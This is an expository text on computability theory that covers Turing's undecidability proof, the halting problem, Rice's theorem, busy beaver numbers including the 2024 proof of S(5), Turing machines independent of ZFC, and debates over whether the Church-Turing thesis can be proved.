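Turing applied this to Hilbert and Ackermann's question by writing, for every machine M, a formula of first-order logic that is provable exactly when M prints a 0 at some point. The formula's predicates describe M's snapshots. In more readable notation than Turing's, Scan(t, s) means that M is scanning square s after t moves, Zero(t, s) means that square s holds a 0 at that time, Blank(t, s) means that it holds a blank, A(t) means that M is in state a, and Next(x, y) means that y is the number after x.

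Each of M's rules becomes a formula. The first rule of the four-state machine, "in state a on a blank, print 0, go right, enter b", turns into this, where ∧ means "and":

∀t∀t′∀s∀s′ [A(t) ∧ Scan(t, s) ∧ Blank(t, s) ∧ Next(t, t′) ∧ Next(s, s′) → B(t′) ∧ Scan(t′, s′) ∧ Zero(t′, s) ∧ …]

The dots stand for the condition that every other square keeps its symbol. The complete formula has the form "if all this holds, then ∃t∃s Zero(t, s)". The "if" part contains all of M's rules, a few facts about the order of the numbers, and the starting position, in which the tape is blank and M is in its first state on the first square.

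Turing had to prove two things about this formula:

- *If M prints a 0, the formula is provable.* The starting position and the rules imply the snapshot after one move, that snapshot implies the next, and so on until a 0 appears. For the four-state machine this takes one step. For a machine that prints its first 0 on the millionth move it takes a million, but the proof exists.
- *If the formula is provable, M prints a 0.* A provable formula is true whatever its predicates mean. Give them the meanings above, and the "if" part correctly describes M, so the conclusion must be true as well.

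Turing's 1937 correction mainly concerned the proof that the formula is provable if the machine prints a 0. One could prove from the original formula that one number comes after another, but not that two numbers are different, so the clause about "every other square" was useless. He added a predicate for "x precedes y", with suitable axioms.

A machine that could decide whether any given formula is provable could be used to build E. E would write out the formula for M, test whether it is provable, and so determine whether M ever prints a 0. Since E does not exist, no machine can decide provability in first-order logic.

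Turing pointed out that his result is quite different from Gödel's. Gödel showed that some statements can be neither proved nor disproved in a particular formal system. If every formula were provable or disprovable, there would be a decision method, which is to list all the proofs until one proves or disproves the formula in question.

The result also holds for formulas of a fairly simple shape, because Turing's formulas can be rewritten with all their quantifiers at the front, in the order ∀∃∀∃∃∃∃. Ramsey's method for formulas with only universal quantifiers therefore cannot be extended to all formulas of this shape.

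### Where the thesis is needed

This theorem covers Turing machines but not yet every effective method. Turing acknowledged the gap at the end of his discussion of D and E. He wrote that he had been using "there is a general process" to mean "there is a machine", and that he could justify this usage only if he could justify his definition of "computable".

Suppose a clerk had an effective method for deciding whether any formula is provable. The clerk could write out the formula for a machine M, apply the method, and find out whether M ever prints a 0. The theorem shows only that no *Turing machine* can do this, so the clerk's method contradicts it only if we add the Church-Turing thesis, which implies that a Turing machine could carry out the method. The argument needs the thesis only to get from "no Turing machine decides this" to "no effective method decides this". Church's proof needs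 his own definition of effective calculability at the same point.

### The halting problem

Textbooks usually present Turing's result as the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input. Turing's 1936 paper does not include this problem, and the machines he regarded as successful never stop. The American logician Martin Davis named the problem in the 1950s and included it in his textbook *Computability and Unsolvability* (1958).

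The usual proof starts by supposing that a machine could always tell whether a given program halts on a given input. We could then use it to build a program called Contrary, which takes the text of any program P and checks whether P halts when given its own text as input. If P would halt, Contrary loops forever. Otherwise, Contrary halts. When Contrary is given its own text, it halts only if the check shows that it doesn't, and runs forever only if the check shows that it halts. The check is wrong in both cases, so the supposed machine cannot exist.

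Turing's result about printing also implies that the halting problem is undecidable. Any machine can be altered so that it stops when it first prints a 0 and never stops otherwise. A test for halting could then be used to test whether any given machine ever prints a 0, which Turing had shown to be impossible.

If a program halts, running it for long enough will show that it does, just as a systematic search will eventually find a proof of a logical formula if one exists. If the program never halts, waiting will not reveal this, though for many programs it can be proved in other ways. The theorem rules out a single method that works for every program, but it does not identify any particular program whose behaviour nobody can work out.

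### Rice's theorem

The American mathematician Henry Gordon Rice showed in 1953 that halting is one of many undecidable questions about programs. His theorem concerns properties of what a program computes, such as "it answers 0 for every input" or "it sorts any list correctly". If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no Turing machine can decide, for every program, whether that program has the property.

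To see why, suppose that a machine could decide one of these properties. Assume that a program which never gives any answer lacks the property. (If such a program has it, the argument works for the opposite property.) Choose some program Q that does have it. To find out whether a program P halts on an input x, write a new program that does two things:

1. It runs P on x and ignores the result.
2. If that finishes, it takes its own input and does whatever Q would do with it.

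If P halts on x, the new program gives the same answers as Q, so it has the property. If P runs forever, the new program never reaches its second step, so it gives no answers and lacks the property. Deciding the property would therefore solve the halting problem.

Rice's theorem does not apply to facts about a program's text, such as whether it is longer than a hundred lines, or to whether a program stops within a thousand steps, which anyone can check by running it. People can also still prove that one particular program sorts correctly, or write programs in a restricted style that makes such proofs easy. These limits on the theorem matter when people cite it in arguments about whether anyone can verify the safety of AI systems.

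### Busy beavers

In 1962 the mathematician Tibor Radó wanted a very simple example of a function that no machine can compute. He considered machines with two symbols, 0 and 1, on a tape that is endless in both directions and starts with a 0 in every square. For a given number of states n, there are only finitely many such machines. Some of them run forever, and S(n) is the largest number of steps any of the others takes before halting. The values of S(n) are called the busy beaver numbers, and some writers write them as BB(n).

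S(n) is the largest number of steps that a halting n-state machine can take when started on a blank tape. If a machine could compute S(n), it could also decide whether any n-state machine halts from a blank tape by running it for S(n) steps, since a machine still running after that will never halt. This version of the halting problem is also undecidable, because a machine can begin by writing its own input on the tape. The same argument works with any upper bound on S(n), so no computable function is at least as large as S(n) for every n.

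Individual values can still be found. Turing noted something similar about the sequence that records which numbers belong to circle-free machines. For all he knew, people might be able to calculate any given number of its digits, but at some point they would need "an essentially new method" to find more.

The first four busy beaver values are 1, 6, 21 and 107. In 1963 Radó called the fourth "entirely hopeless at present", and Allen Brady did not publish a proof of it until 1983. Part of the proof depended on Brady reading long printouts of individual machines and judging that they would never stop.

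In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps:

| State | On reading 0 | On reading 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | print 1, right, go to B | print 1, left, go to C |
| B | print 1, right, go to C | print 1, right, go to B |
| C | print 1, right, go to D | print 0, left, go to E |
| D | print 1, left, go to A | print 1, left, go to D |
| E | print 1, right, halt | print 0, left, go to A |

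Brady predicted in 1990 that nobody would ever prove that this was the maximum. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes how an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge proved it in 2024. Tristan Stérin had started the project in 2022. Hundreds of people took part, most of them without an academic position and some anonymous.

Each of the ten entries in a five-state table can be filled in 21 ways, which makes 16,679,880,978,201 machines. The proof reduces this to 181,385,789 by starting with an empty table and filling in an entry only when the running machine reaches it, so machines that differ only in rules they never use count as one.

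Showing that a machine halts within 47 million steps is easy, because a computer can run it. The hard part was showing that all the others run forever. Contributors wrote programs called deciders, each of which handles a large family of machines. Most deciders look for a set of tape configurations that includes every configuration the machine reaches. If no step leads out of the set, and no configuration in it makes the machine halt, the machine runs forever.

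The deciders left 13 machines undecided, and each needed its own proof. One of them enters a repeating loop only after more than 5 × 10⁵¹ steps, so nobody could have found the loop by simple simulation. The proof for another is almost 7,000 lines long.

In spring 2024, a contributor known as mxdys put the whole argument into the proof assistant Coq (now called Rocq), software that checks every step of a proof. Blanchard and colleagues stress that this check guarantees no machine was overlooked. It also confirmed S(4) = 107, which had previously depended on people reading printouts.

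### The sixth value

Nobody knows S(6). BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* gives the best lower bound as about 10↑↑10↑↑10↑↑8.1, from a machine that mxdys found in June 2025. The notation 10↑↑3 means 10 to the power of 10 to the power of 10, a tower of three tens. The value of a tower of about eight tens sets the number of tens in a second tower, and the value of the second sets the number of tens in a third, which equals the lower bound. According to Quanta Magazine's *Busy Beaver Hunters Reach Numbers That Overwhelm Ordinary Math* (2025), writing out such numbers in standard notation is physically impossible.

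Besides dealing with the size of the number, anyone who wants to establish S(6) has to settle whether a six-state machine known as Antihydra ever halts. Antihydra starts from 8 and keeps multiplying by one and a half, rounding down, which gives 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, 135 and so on. It halts only if at some point the odd numbers so far outnumber the even ones by more than two to one. Odd and even numbers seem to come about equally often, so it almost certainly never halts, but nobody has proved this. The question resembles the Collatz conjecture, a famously difficult problem about repeatedly halving even numbers, and tripling odd ones and adding one. According to BusyBeaverWiki, 1,303 six-state machines were still undecided on 30 October 2026, or 608 if equivalent ones count once.

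With more states, a machine can test well-known conjectures. Blanchard and colleagues mention a 25-state machine that checks each even number in turn and halts if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. It runs forever if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, so any proof of the value of S(25) would also settle the conjecture. Another machine, with 744 states, halts only if the Riemann hypothesis is false. The proof of the hypothesis with AI in November 2026 therefore also showed that this machine never halts.

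### Machines that set theory cannot settle

A machine can also search for contradictions in mathematics itself. Almost all of mathematics can be derived from ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, and a machine can list every proof from these axioms and halt if one of them proves 0 = 1. If ZFC is consistent, this machine runs forever, but ZFC cannot prove that it does, because Gödel showed that a consistent theory of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. ZFC therefore cannot establish the value of S(n), where n is the number of states in the machine, even though that value is a definite number.

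In *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory*, Yedidia and Aaronson (2016) presented the first explicit machine of this kind, with 7,910 states. Others have since built much smaller ones. The history in BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* includes these:

| States | Date | Found by |
|---|---|---|
| 7,910 | May 2016 | Adam Yedidia and Scott Aaronson |
| 748 | May 2016 | Stefan O'Rear |
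| 643 | July 2024 | Rohan Ridenour |
| 549 | July 2025 | Andrew Wade |
| 432 | August 2025 | Andrew Wade |
| 335 | 11 October 2026 | Jeff Ketchersid |
| 254 | 13 October 2026 | Mira, using ChatGPT |
| 230 | 19 October 2026 | Elliot Glazer, using ChatGPT |
| 215 | 21 October 2026 | Vladimir Reshetnikov |

People still cite the figure of 549 states, but it was out of date by August 2025. The three smallest machines have proofs checked in Rocq, while the original machine relied on a result with no published proof.

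One way to save states is to search for contradictions in a simpler theory that is consistent exactly if ZFC is. The theory behind the 230-state machine seems to need only one axiom scheme, a template that generates infinitely many axioms, as theHigherGeometer (2026) noted on the social network Mathstodon. A 192-state machine from November 2026 does not break the record because it looks for a contradiction in New Foundations, a different set theory (theHigherGeometer, 2026).

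Stronger axioms can prove that the 215-state machine never halts, but they cannot prove their own consistency either, so there are other machines whose halting they cannot decide. BusyBeaverWiki lists one with 493 states for ZFC plus an axiom asserting that certain enormous infinite sets exist.

ZFC can prove the value of S(5), so the first busy beaver number whose value it cannot prove is between S(6) and S(215). In 2020 Aaronson conjectured that this number is S(20) at the latest. After the new lower bound for S(6), Aaronson (2025), in *BusyBeaver(6) is really quite large*, wondered whether ZFC might already fail at seven, eight or nine states.

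## Turing's argument from human calculation

A proof that no Turing machine can solve a problem applies to a clerk with pencil and paper only if the Church-Turing thesis is true. Turing defended the thesis in section 9 of his 1936 paper by asking what a person can do while computing a number. One of his three arguments uses first-order logic and bears on the dispute over whether anyone can prove the thesis. The other two concern a person at a desk. According to Szabó's *Human and Machine Computation* (2017), most scholars now regard Turing's analysis of that person as the most convincing argument for the thesis.

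### The limits on the clerk

Turing's clerk writes symbols on paper divided into squares, like a child's arithmetic book. Turing thought everyone would agree that the paper could just as well be a long strip one square high. He then set these limits on the clerk:

- *Finitely many symbols.* If infinitely many different symbols could go in a square, some would differ so little that the clerk would confuse them. The limit costs the clerk nothing, because a string of symbols can do the work of a new one, as 17 does.
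- *A bounded view.* The clerk can take in at most some fixed number of squares at once, which Turing called B. Nobody can tell at a glance whether 9999999999999999 and 999999999999999 are the same number.
- *Finitely many states of mind.* Turing's reason is the same as for symbols, that some of an infinite number would be too alike to keep apart. A clerk who needs a more complicated state of mind can write more on the paper instead.
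- *Bounded shifts of attention.* Each square that the clerk turns to lies within some fixed distance, L squares, of one that the clerk was just looking at.
- *Simple steps.* In one step the clerk changes at most one symbol, on a square in view, or shifts attention to another square. Either may go with a change in state of mind. The symbols in view and the present state of mind together determine the step.

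Turing considered the objection that the limit on shifts is too strict because a clerk can jump to a distant square that bears a special mark. He replied that allowing such jumps does not affect his argument if the mark is a single symbol, because there are only finitely many symbols. If the mark is a long string, finding it is not a simple step. A reader of a very long paper who finds the words "applying Theorem 157767733443477" has to compare that number with others figure by figure, perhaps ticking the figures off in pencil.

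The American logician Wilfried Sieg reduced these limits to two principles, quoted in Boker and Dershowitz's *What is the Church-Turing Thesis?* (2022). Boundedness means the clerk can immediately recognise only a bounded number of configurations. Locality means the clerk can change only what he or she immediately recognises.

### From many squares to one

Turing next described a machine that does the clerk's work step for step. It has one internal state for each of the clerk's states of mind, scans B squares at once, and can shift its view by up to L squares in a single move. The remaining step is to show that an ordinary Turing machine, which scans one square and moves one square at a time, can do the same work.

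Suppose the clerk sees three squares at a time and uses ten digits and a blank. There are 11 × 11 × 11 = 1,331 possible views. The ordinary machine reads the three squares one at a time and records what it has read in its state. If the clerk has 50 states of mind, the machine needs 50 × 1,331 = 66,550 states to record every combination of a state of mind and a view, plus some more for moving back and forth. It then goes to the square the clerk would change, makes the same change, and carries out any shift of up to L squares as a series of single moves. If the squares in view are not adjacent, the machine can mark them on the tape to find them again.

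The rule table is long, but it is finite and complete before the work begins. Without the limits on the number of symbols, states of mind and squares seen at once, the table could be infinite, and the argument would fail.

However rich a clerk's state of mind may be, it affects the calculation only through what the clerk does on seeing each possible view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this point to answer the doubt that a state of mind is anything like a state of a machine, which Turing once described as an arrangement of levers and wheels. A table of 1,331 lines completely records what the clerk does in one state of mind, and 50 such tables cover all the clerk's states of mind.

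### A note in place of a state of mind

Turing also gave an argument that avoids states of mind. A clerk can always stop work, forget all about it and resume later, but only if they leave a note explaining how to continue. Turing imagined a clerk who does this after every step. Each note must enable the clerk to carry out one step and write the next note.

For example, when adding 47 and 38, the clerk might add 7 and 8, write a 5, and leave the note "Add the digits in the tens column, add 1, and write the result to the left of the 5." Someone who had never seen the sum could finish it from this note and what is already on the paper. The note includes the carried 1, which the clerk would ordinarily keep in mind.

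The symbols on the tape and the current note together form one string, which completely determines the state of the calculation. Turing assumed that first-order logic can express the rules for getting from one string to the next. If so, a machine can write out the strings in order and so compute the number. The argument does not depend on any view of how the mind works. Turing set no limit on the length of a note.

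### Agreement and the lack of a counterexample

As further evidence, Turing showed that his machines can compute many numbers that mathematicians use, including π, e, and every real number that solves a polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients. To compute π, a machine can sum the series 4(1 − 1/3 + 1/5 − …), using a rule for how many terms it needs to determine each digit.

In 1952 Kleene surveyed the evidence again and found that every effectively calculable function anyone had tested was computable by a Turing machine. Every known way of making new calculable functions out of old ones also had a counterpart for machines. For instance, if one machine computes f and another computes g, a third can compute g(f(x)) by running them in turn. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, logicians still agree on the thesis, as Turing said they did in 1948.

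The agreement of different definitions also supports the thesis. The proposals of Church, Turing and Post all pick out the same functions, as do several later ones, including Andrei Markov's rules for rewriting strings (1951) and the register machines of John Shepherdson and Howard Sturgis (1963), which store whole numbers in numbered places. Gödel remarked in 1946 how unusual this is, since what one can prove depends on the formal system, and stronger axioms prove more. Computability does not depend on the formalism in this way, and adding features to a full programming language does not let it compute any new functions.

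The logician Georg Kreisel was not persuaded by the agreement between the definitions, and in 1965 he asked what rules out "a systematic error". Proofs that several definitions are equivalent show that either all of them capture effective calculation or none does, but not which. His worry has some force against the earliest definitions, because they were less independent than they look and could share a mistake. As Szabó points out, Gödel and Church both started from the evaluation of a function inside a formal calculus, and so did Hilbert and Bernays in 1939.

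Turing did not start there, so his agreement with the others is stronger evidence than their agreement with one another. His argument about the clerk also does not depend on agreement. Any error in it must be in the limits he set on the clerk or in the reduction to a machine, and critics can examine both.

### How Gödel came to accept the thesis

Turing's analysis of a human clerk changed Gödel's view of effective calculability. Church had earlier proposed to Gödel that effective calculability was the same as lambda-definability, and he told Kleene in a letter of 29 November 1935 that Gödel had called the idea "thoroughly unsatisfactory". Church replied to Gödel that if he proposed any definition that seemed even partly satisfactory, Church would undertake to prove that lambda-definability covered it. Gödel suggested looking instead for axioms that state the generally accepted properties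 of effective calculation. He had also defined the general recursive functions, which Church later used, in lectures at Princeton in 1934, but he later said that at the time he was "not at all convinced" that they covered every possible kind of recursion.

Turing's paper removed these doubts. In a manuscript from the late 1930s, Gödel wrote that Turing had established the correct definition of mechanical computability "beyond any doubt". He later told the logician Hao Wang that nobody who understood the question and knew Turing's definition could choose a different concept.

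Church argued that a calculation is recursive as a whole if each step is recursive, but he gave little reason to think that each step must be. Turing worked out what the steps can be from what a person can see, remember and do. Church granted in his 1937 review that Turing's version made the identification of computability with effectiveness "evident immediately".

Gödel's approval is testimony from an expert who had resisted the idea, not a further argument. Szabó notes that Gödel's manuscript describes Turing's machines rather oddly, as devices with a finite number of parts that produce values when someone turns a crank. He adds that Gödel never indicated where Turing had shown the equivalence Gödel credited to him.

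### The precedent of Ackermann's function

Logicians had already been wrong once about which functions people can calculate. In the 1920s, the leading candidate for the class of calculable functions was the primitive recursive functions. These are built from a few trivial functions, such as "add one", by substitution and by a rule that gives a function's value at 0 and then its value at n + 1 in terms of its value at n. Multiplication is an example, since x × 0 = 0 and x × (n + 1) = (x × n) + x, and powers come from multiplication in the same way. Almost every function that people meet in practice is primitive recursive, and according to the logician Henk Barendregt, quoted by Boker and Dershowitz, logicians thought for some time that the class included everything calculable.

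In 1928 Ackermann published a function that anyone can calculate by rote but that is not primitive recursive. A simplified version with two inputs is now standard:

A(0, n) = n + 1
A(m + 1, 0) = A(m, 1)
A(m + 1, n + 1) = A(m, A(m + 1, n))

The third line turns A(1, 1) into A(0, A(1, 0)). The second line turns A(1, 0) into A(0, 1), which is 2 by the first line. That leaves A(0, 2), which is 3. The calculation always ends because each use of the equations either lowers the first input or keeps it the same and lowers the second.

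The values grow at very different speeds for different first inputs. A(1, n) is n + 2, A(2, n) is 2n + 3, and A(3, n) is 2ⁿ⁺³ − 3, while A(4, 2) has 19,729 digits. For every primitive recursive function f, there is some m for which f(n) is smaller than A(m, n) for every n. If A were primitive recursive, then A(n, n) would be too, so it would be smaller than A(m, n) for some fixed m and every n. But when n equals m, A(m, m) would be smaller than itself, so A is not primitive recursive.

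Ackermann found a calculable function that is not primitive recursive, and someone might similarly find one that no Turing machine can compute. Robin Gandy, Turing's student and friend, allowed that a genius might one day establish an entirely new sort of calculation. In 2008, Nachum Dershowitz and Yuri Gurevich pointed out that physicists found Newtonian mechanics lacking after it had stood for much longer than the thesis had.

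The best answer is that the known methods for constructing a calculable function that is not primitive recursive do not work for Turing machines. One such method is to list the definitions of all primitive recursive functions, take the nth function's value at n, and add one. The result is calculable and differs from every function on the list. The same method fails for a list of all Turing machines because the nth machine may give no result for n, and Turing's diagonal argument showed that no Turing machine can pick out the machines that always give a result.

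Ackermann's function outgrows every primitive recursive function, but a clerk can calculate it by following Ackermann's three equations. The busy beaver numbers outgrow every computable function, but nobody has such instructions for them, and finding S(5) took decades of ingenuity. Ackermann's success is therefore a weak reason to expect a new kind of calculation, though this does not rule one out.

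### Paper with two dimensions

Gandy accepted the thesis but thought that Turing had argued "much too briefly" when he replaced the sheet of paper with a tape. In a long multiplication, the clerk glances from a digit to the one directly below it. If the rows are laid end to end on a tape, the lower digit may be thousands of squares away, and moving to it in one step would break Turing's limit on how far the clerk's attention can shift. Gandy said it was not totally obvious that the work remains "local" on a tape.

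The machine can't make the jump in a single step, but the result of the calculation does not change. Suppose the sheet has the rows 0473 and 0128, which the machine stores as 0473/0128/. To find the square below the 7, the machine marks the 7 and pairs off the squares of the first row, up to the mark, with those of the second. It pairs three squares and arrives at the 2. A wider sheet takes more steps, but the rule table stays the same. Turing allowed for this when he discussed the long theorem number, writing that if people insist on other "immediately recognisable" squares, his argument still stands as long as a machine of his kind can find them.

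Clerks may also use diagrams or other arrangements that do not fit neatly into rows. Sieg's version of the analysis covers many of these, because it applies to calculations on strings and on any other finite configuration that can be encoded as a certain kind of finite set. As Szabó explains, Sieg proved that a Turing machine can match every such calculation that obeys his principles. People might use some arrangements that cannot be encoded this way, but nobody has produced a calculation that depends on one.

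### Kalmár's method without a fixed method

Few papers have opposed the thesis, as Szabó (2017) remarks in *Kalmár's Argument Against the Plausibility of Church's Thesis*. He discusses one from 1959 by the Hungarian mathematician László Kalmár, who wanted to show that the thesis was implausible, not to refute it. On the paper's opening page, which Ádám and Dömösi (1986) reproduce in *Kalmár László*, Kalmár wrote that nobody can prove or disprove the thesis in the exact mathematical sense, because mathematicians use one of the two notions it equates without an exact definition.

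Kalmár's example concerned the zeros of a function, but the argument works the same way for the halting problem. To find out whether a program ever halts, someone could run it while looking for a proof, by any correct means, that it never will. If every program that runs forever has such a proof, this method would settle the question for every program, which no Turing machine can do. Kalmár thought that defenders of the thesis must therefore believe that some program runs forever although no correct means could prove it, and he found that hard to accept.

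Elliott Mendelson, an American logician, defended the thesis against Kalmár in 1963. The strongest reply is that "look for a proof by any correct means" is not an effective method, because the instruction is inexact and following it takes ingenuity. If we make it exact by allowing only proofs from the axioms of ZFC, a clerk could search by rote, but so could a Turing machine. If ZFC is consistent, that search would never settle whether the 215-state machine that looks for a contradiction in ZFC ever halts. The thesis also does not have the consequence that troubled Kalmár, because mathematicians could still eventually find a proof for every program that runs forever, as long as no finite list of instructions would lead them to all of these proofs.

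Kalmár used a broader definition, on which a function is effectively calculable if one can calculate each of its values in a finite number of steps, even if every value needs its own method. Taken literally, this definition is too broad. It makes the halting problem effectively solvable, because for any single program either "write yes" or "write no" is a correct method. Kalmár could require us to know that the answer is right, but then we need a proof, and finding one may take insight.

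This rested on his conviction that effective calculability is a "pre-mathematical" concept whose extension must keep changing as mathematics develops. That may well be true of what mathematicians can solve, but it is harder to believe of what a clerk can do by rote, because no discovery since 1936 has enlarged it.

### Gödel's later objection

In 1972 Gödel published a short note on what he called a philosophical error in Turing's paper. *Intuition and Ingenuity* (Chen 2022) quotes the note at length. Gödel thought Turing had argued that mental procedures cannot go beyond mechanical ones, and objected that the mind in use is "not static, but constantly developing". He argued that we understand abstract terms more precisely as we use them, and keep acquiring new ones. In his view, the number of distinguishable states of mind may be finite at any moment, but may grow without limit in the course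 of a procedure. His example was the search for ever stronger axioms about infinite sets.

Kleene replied that an algorithm must be complete before anyone uses it. One person must be able to explain it fully to another in a finite conversation, without relying on states of mind that neither has yet reached. He called Gödel's prospect "pie in the sky". His reply also justifies Turing's limit on states of mind better than Turing's own remark about confusing similar ones, because finite instructions can distinguish only finitely many states, whatever the human mind is like.

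Wang argued that a mind does not surpass machines merely because its number of states grows. If each stage of development follows from the last by a computable rule, one machine can go through all the stages. Turing's universal machine already imitates machines with far more states than its own by storing their descriptions on its tape. Gödel's argument therefore needs a kind of development that no machine can follow but that still counts as a procedure.

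Chen thinks Kleene was wrong to read Gödel as attacking Turing's definition of a mechanical procedure. Gödel had said explicitly that the existence of finite procedures that are not mechanical would not affect whether the definition was adequate. On this reading, which fits Gödel's continued praise for the definition, the note disputes a wider claim about the mind, not the thesis about rote calculation. Turing probably did not make that wider claim in 1936. He was writing about a person computing a number, and he assumed only that finitely many states of mind matter to the analysis.

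Gödel did not claim to have a counterexample. He conceded that nobody yet understood the process of finding stronger axioms well enough to make it well defined, and that constructing a well-defined procedure that yielded a non-recursive function would require a much better understanding of the basic concepts of mathematics.

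## Whether the thesis can be proved

Turing did not regard his argument about the clerk as a proof. He wrote in 1936 that all arguments for the thesis are bound to be appeals to intuition, and for that reason "rather unsatisfactory mathematically". Gandy thought this too modest. Boker and Dershowitz report that he considered Turing's reasoning as rigorous as many proofs that mathematicians accept. Logicians still disagree about whether the thesis can be proved, and several have published arguments that they or others consider proofs.

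### A hypothesis or a convention

Post wanted Church's definition treated as a hypothesis, though he thought the work of Church and others had already taken it well beyond that stage. He believed that calling it a definition hid a fundamental discovery about the limits of human mathematical ability. Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008), in *A Natural Axiomatization of Computability and Proof of Church's Thesis*, quote his later remark that the matter calls for "psychological analysis of the mental processes involved", not mathematical proof.

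Kleene argued in 1952 that nobody can prove the thesis because effective calculability is a "somewhat vague intuitive" notion, which the thesis is meant to make precise.

Turing returned to the question in a popular 1954 article on puzzles, where he discussed a close relative of the thesis, that every systematic method corresponds to a puzzle in which a player replaces strings of symbols according to fixed rules. He wrote that "propaganda is more appropriate to it than proof", because its status is "something between a theorem and a definition". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he would probably have said the same of the thesis about his machines. In a handwritten note, he compared "systematic method" with "vegetable", a word people understand well enough until a greengrocer or a microbiologist asks whether it covers rhubarb or streptococci. To show that no systematic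 method exists, one has to be able to say of any proposed method whether it is systematic.

Ladha, Luo and Tian (2026), in *Feasibilism, Explication, and the Cobham-Edmonds Thesis*, call the Church-Turing thesis a rare and unusually successful explication, the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's term for replacing an inexact concept with an exact one that preserves its ordinary use and is more useful in theory. An explication often involves a choice. For example, Carnap split "probability" into two concepts, one for how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis and one for how often something happens in the long run. Ladha, Luo and Tian find less choice with effective calculability, because several independent definitions agree.

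The thesis is more than a convention, because a counterexample could refute it, as Ackermann's function refuted the earlier proposal about primitive recursive functions. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* therefore treats the thesis as a belief to be weighed against evidence, as in science.

### Whether a vague term rules out proof

*On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) also claims that a rigorous proof is impossible. Mendelson, who had defended the thesis against Kalmár, argued in 1990 that vagueness is no reason to think a proof impossible. Hardly anyone disputes the converse of the thesis, and the argument for it is simply that a clerk can follow any machine's table. Mendelson called this argument "as clear a proof as I have seen in mathematics", although one of its terms is vague. The philosopher Janet Folina and others reply that an argument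 about an informal notion should not be called a proof at all.

Mendelson's other example was the function. Mathematicians identify a function with a set of ordered pairs. This links an intuitive notion to an exact one, but they do not regard it as an open hypothesis. He added that "set" is no clearer a notion than "function".

A proof about a vague term needs only some feature that everything the term covers clearly has. For example, we know that no vegetable is made of iron without deciding whether rhubarb is a vegetable. A proof of the thesis would likewise need to identify features that every effective method has, and show that a Turing machine can carry out any method with those features. The attempts at proof differ in the features they choose.

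### Calculation inside a logic

Church's argument started from a system of symbolic logic. He called a function F calculable within the logic if, for every number m, the logic has a theorem stating the value of F(m). To find F(5), we list the theorems until one of the form "F(5) = n" appears. If the list of axioms and the rules of inference are recursive, this search is recursive too, and so is F.

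Church required only that each rule be an effectively calculable operation, and then said that he would "interpret this to mean" that each rule is recursive. That assumes for single steps what the thesis claims for whole calculations. Sieg called this the "stumbling block" in the argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds that Church gave no compelling reason for the step, though it does not call the reasoning circular. A sceptic can reject the argument by saying that some rule might be effective without being recursive. Church defended the step by saying that without some such interpretation it is hard to see how "algorithm" could have any exact meaning.

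Turing avoided the difficulty in the second of his three arguments by choosing a particular logic, first-order logic, whose rules are known. He described a machine that finds every provable formula. Suppose a formula describes a sequence of 0s and 1s, and we can prove from it what each digit is. For example, "the first digit is 0, and every digit differs from the one before" lets us prove that the fourth digit is 1. A machine can search the proofs until it finds the first digit, print it, and then do the same for each later digit. Conversely, the digits that any of Turing's machines prints can be proved from a formula describing that machine. The sequences that first-order logic can calculate are therefore exactly the computable ones.

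A sceptic has to accept this theorem but can reject the assumption that first-order logic can express every calculation a clerk might do.

### Kripke's argument from deduction

The American philosopher Saul Kripke made that assumption the centre of his own case. In the abstract of a lecture, Kripke (2000), in *From the Church-Turing Thesis to the First-Order Algorithm Theorem*, doubted that Turing's analysis of the clerk could meet modern standards of rigour as a proof. His alternative, published in full in 2013, has four steps:

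1. *A computation is a deduction.* Its steps follow logically from the instructions. If the instructions are "put 2 in location r" and then "add 3 to what is in r", it follows that r ends up holding 5.
2. *First-order logic can express the steps of any mathematical argument.* Kripke called this Hilbert's thesis.
3. *Whatever follows logically in first-order logic has a formal proof.* This is Gödel's completeness theorem.
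4. *A machine can find every such proof.* Turing had shown this in his second argument.

Together, these steps imply that a Turing machine can do any computation a human being can. The last two are theorems, so a sceptic has to dispute one of the first two.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that the first step does not single out computation, because the result of carrying out any instructions can be deduced in this way, even instructions that no clerk could follow. For example, the result of "write 1 if this program halts and 0 if it does not" follows once we add a premise stating whether the program halts, but in general it does not follow from the instruction alone. Kripke's argument therefore depends on limiting the premises to what the clerk has at the start, which must be a finite list or one that a machine can generate. Kripke did speak of a finite number of instructions,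 and the definition of an effective method also requires this.

Hilbert's thesis is more open to challenge. Although the thesis is named after him, Hilbert regarded second-order logic, which also has quantifiers over properties, as indispensable. No machine can list all the valid formulas of second-order logic, so Kripke's argument would fail if calculation needed the full strength of that logic. The usual defence of Hilbert's thesis is that all of mathematics can be reduced to set theory, a first-order theory. Berk (1982) argued in *Hilbert's Thesis* that this reduction establishes the thesis only for someone who already presupposes it.

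The computer scientist Michael Rabin raised a different objection at a lecture Kripke gave in 2006. Someone who doubts the Church-Turing thesis can imagine a stronger logic, whose proofs people could check by an effective method but no Turing machine could check. Rabin added that such a logic would surprise him as much as a machine more powerful than Turing's would.

Kripke's argument rests the thesis on something new, the long success of mathematicians in writing their proofs in first-order form. He said that all contemporary logicians believe the assumption he needed. That is strong support, but the Church-Turing thesis already had support of this kind.

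### Sieg's axioms for the clerk

Sieg turned his principles of boundedness and locality into formal axioms. He represents each stage of a calculation as a finite set whose members may themselves be finite sets, and so on down to basic objects. There is a finite list of the kinds of part that the clerk can recognise at once. Boker and Dershowitz explain the three axioms, which in plain words are:

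- Each stage contains exactly one largest part of a kind on the list, and this part determines what happens next.
- A fixed operation turns that part into a corresponding part of the next stage.
- Everything else is carried over unchanged.

For example, Turing's four-state machine has the snapshot 0□c□ just before its third move. The operation replaces c□, which shows state c on a blank, with 1d□ and leaves the 0□ in front unchanged.

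Sieg regards his result that a Turing machine can match any such calculation as a theorem about the systems that meet his conditions. A sceptic has to find something a clerk can do by rote that violates those conditions, or an arrangement on paper that his sets cannot represent. Kripke and Gurevich both thought the sets too special to model every calculation faithfully.

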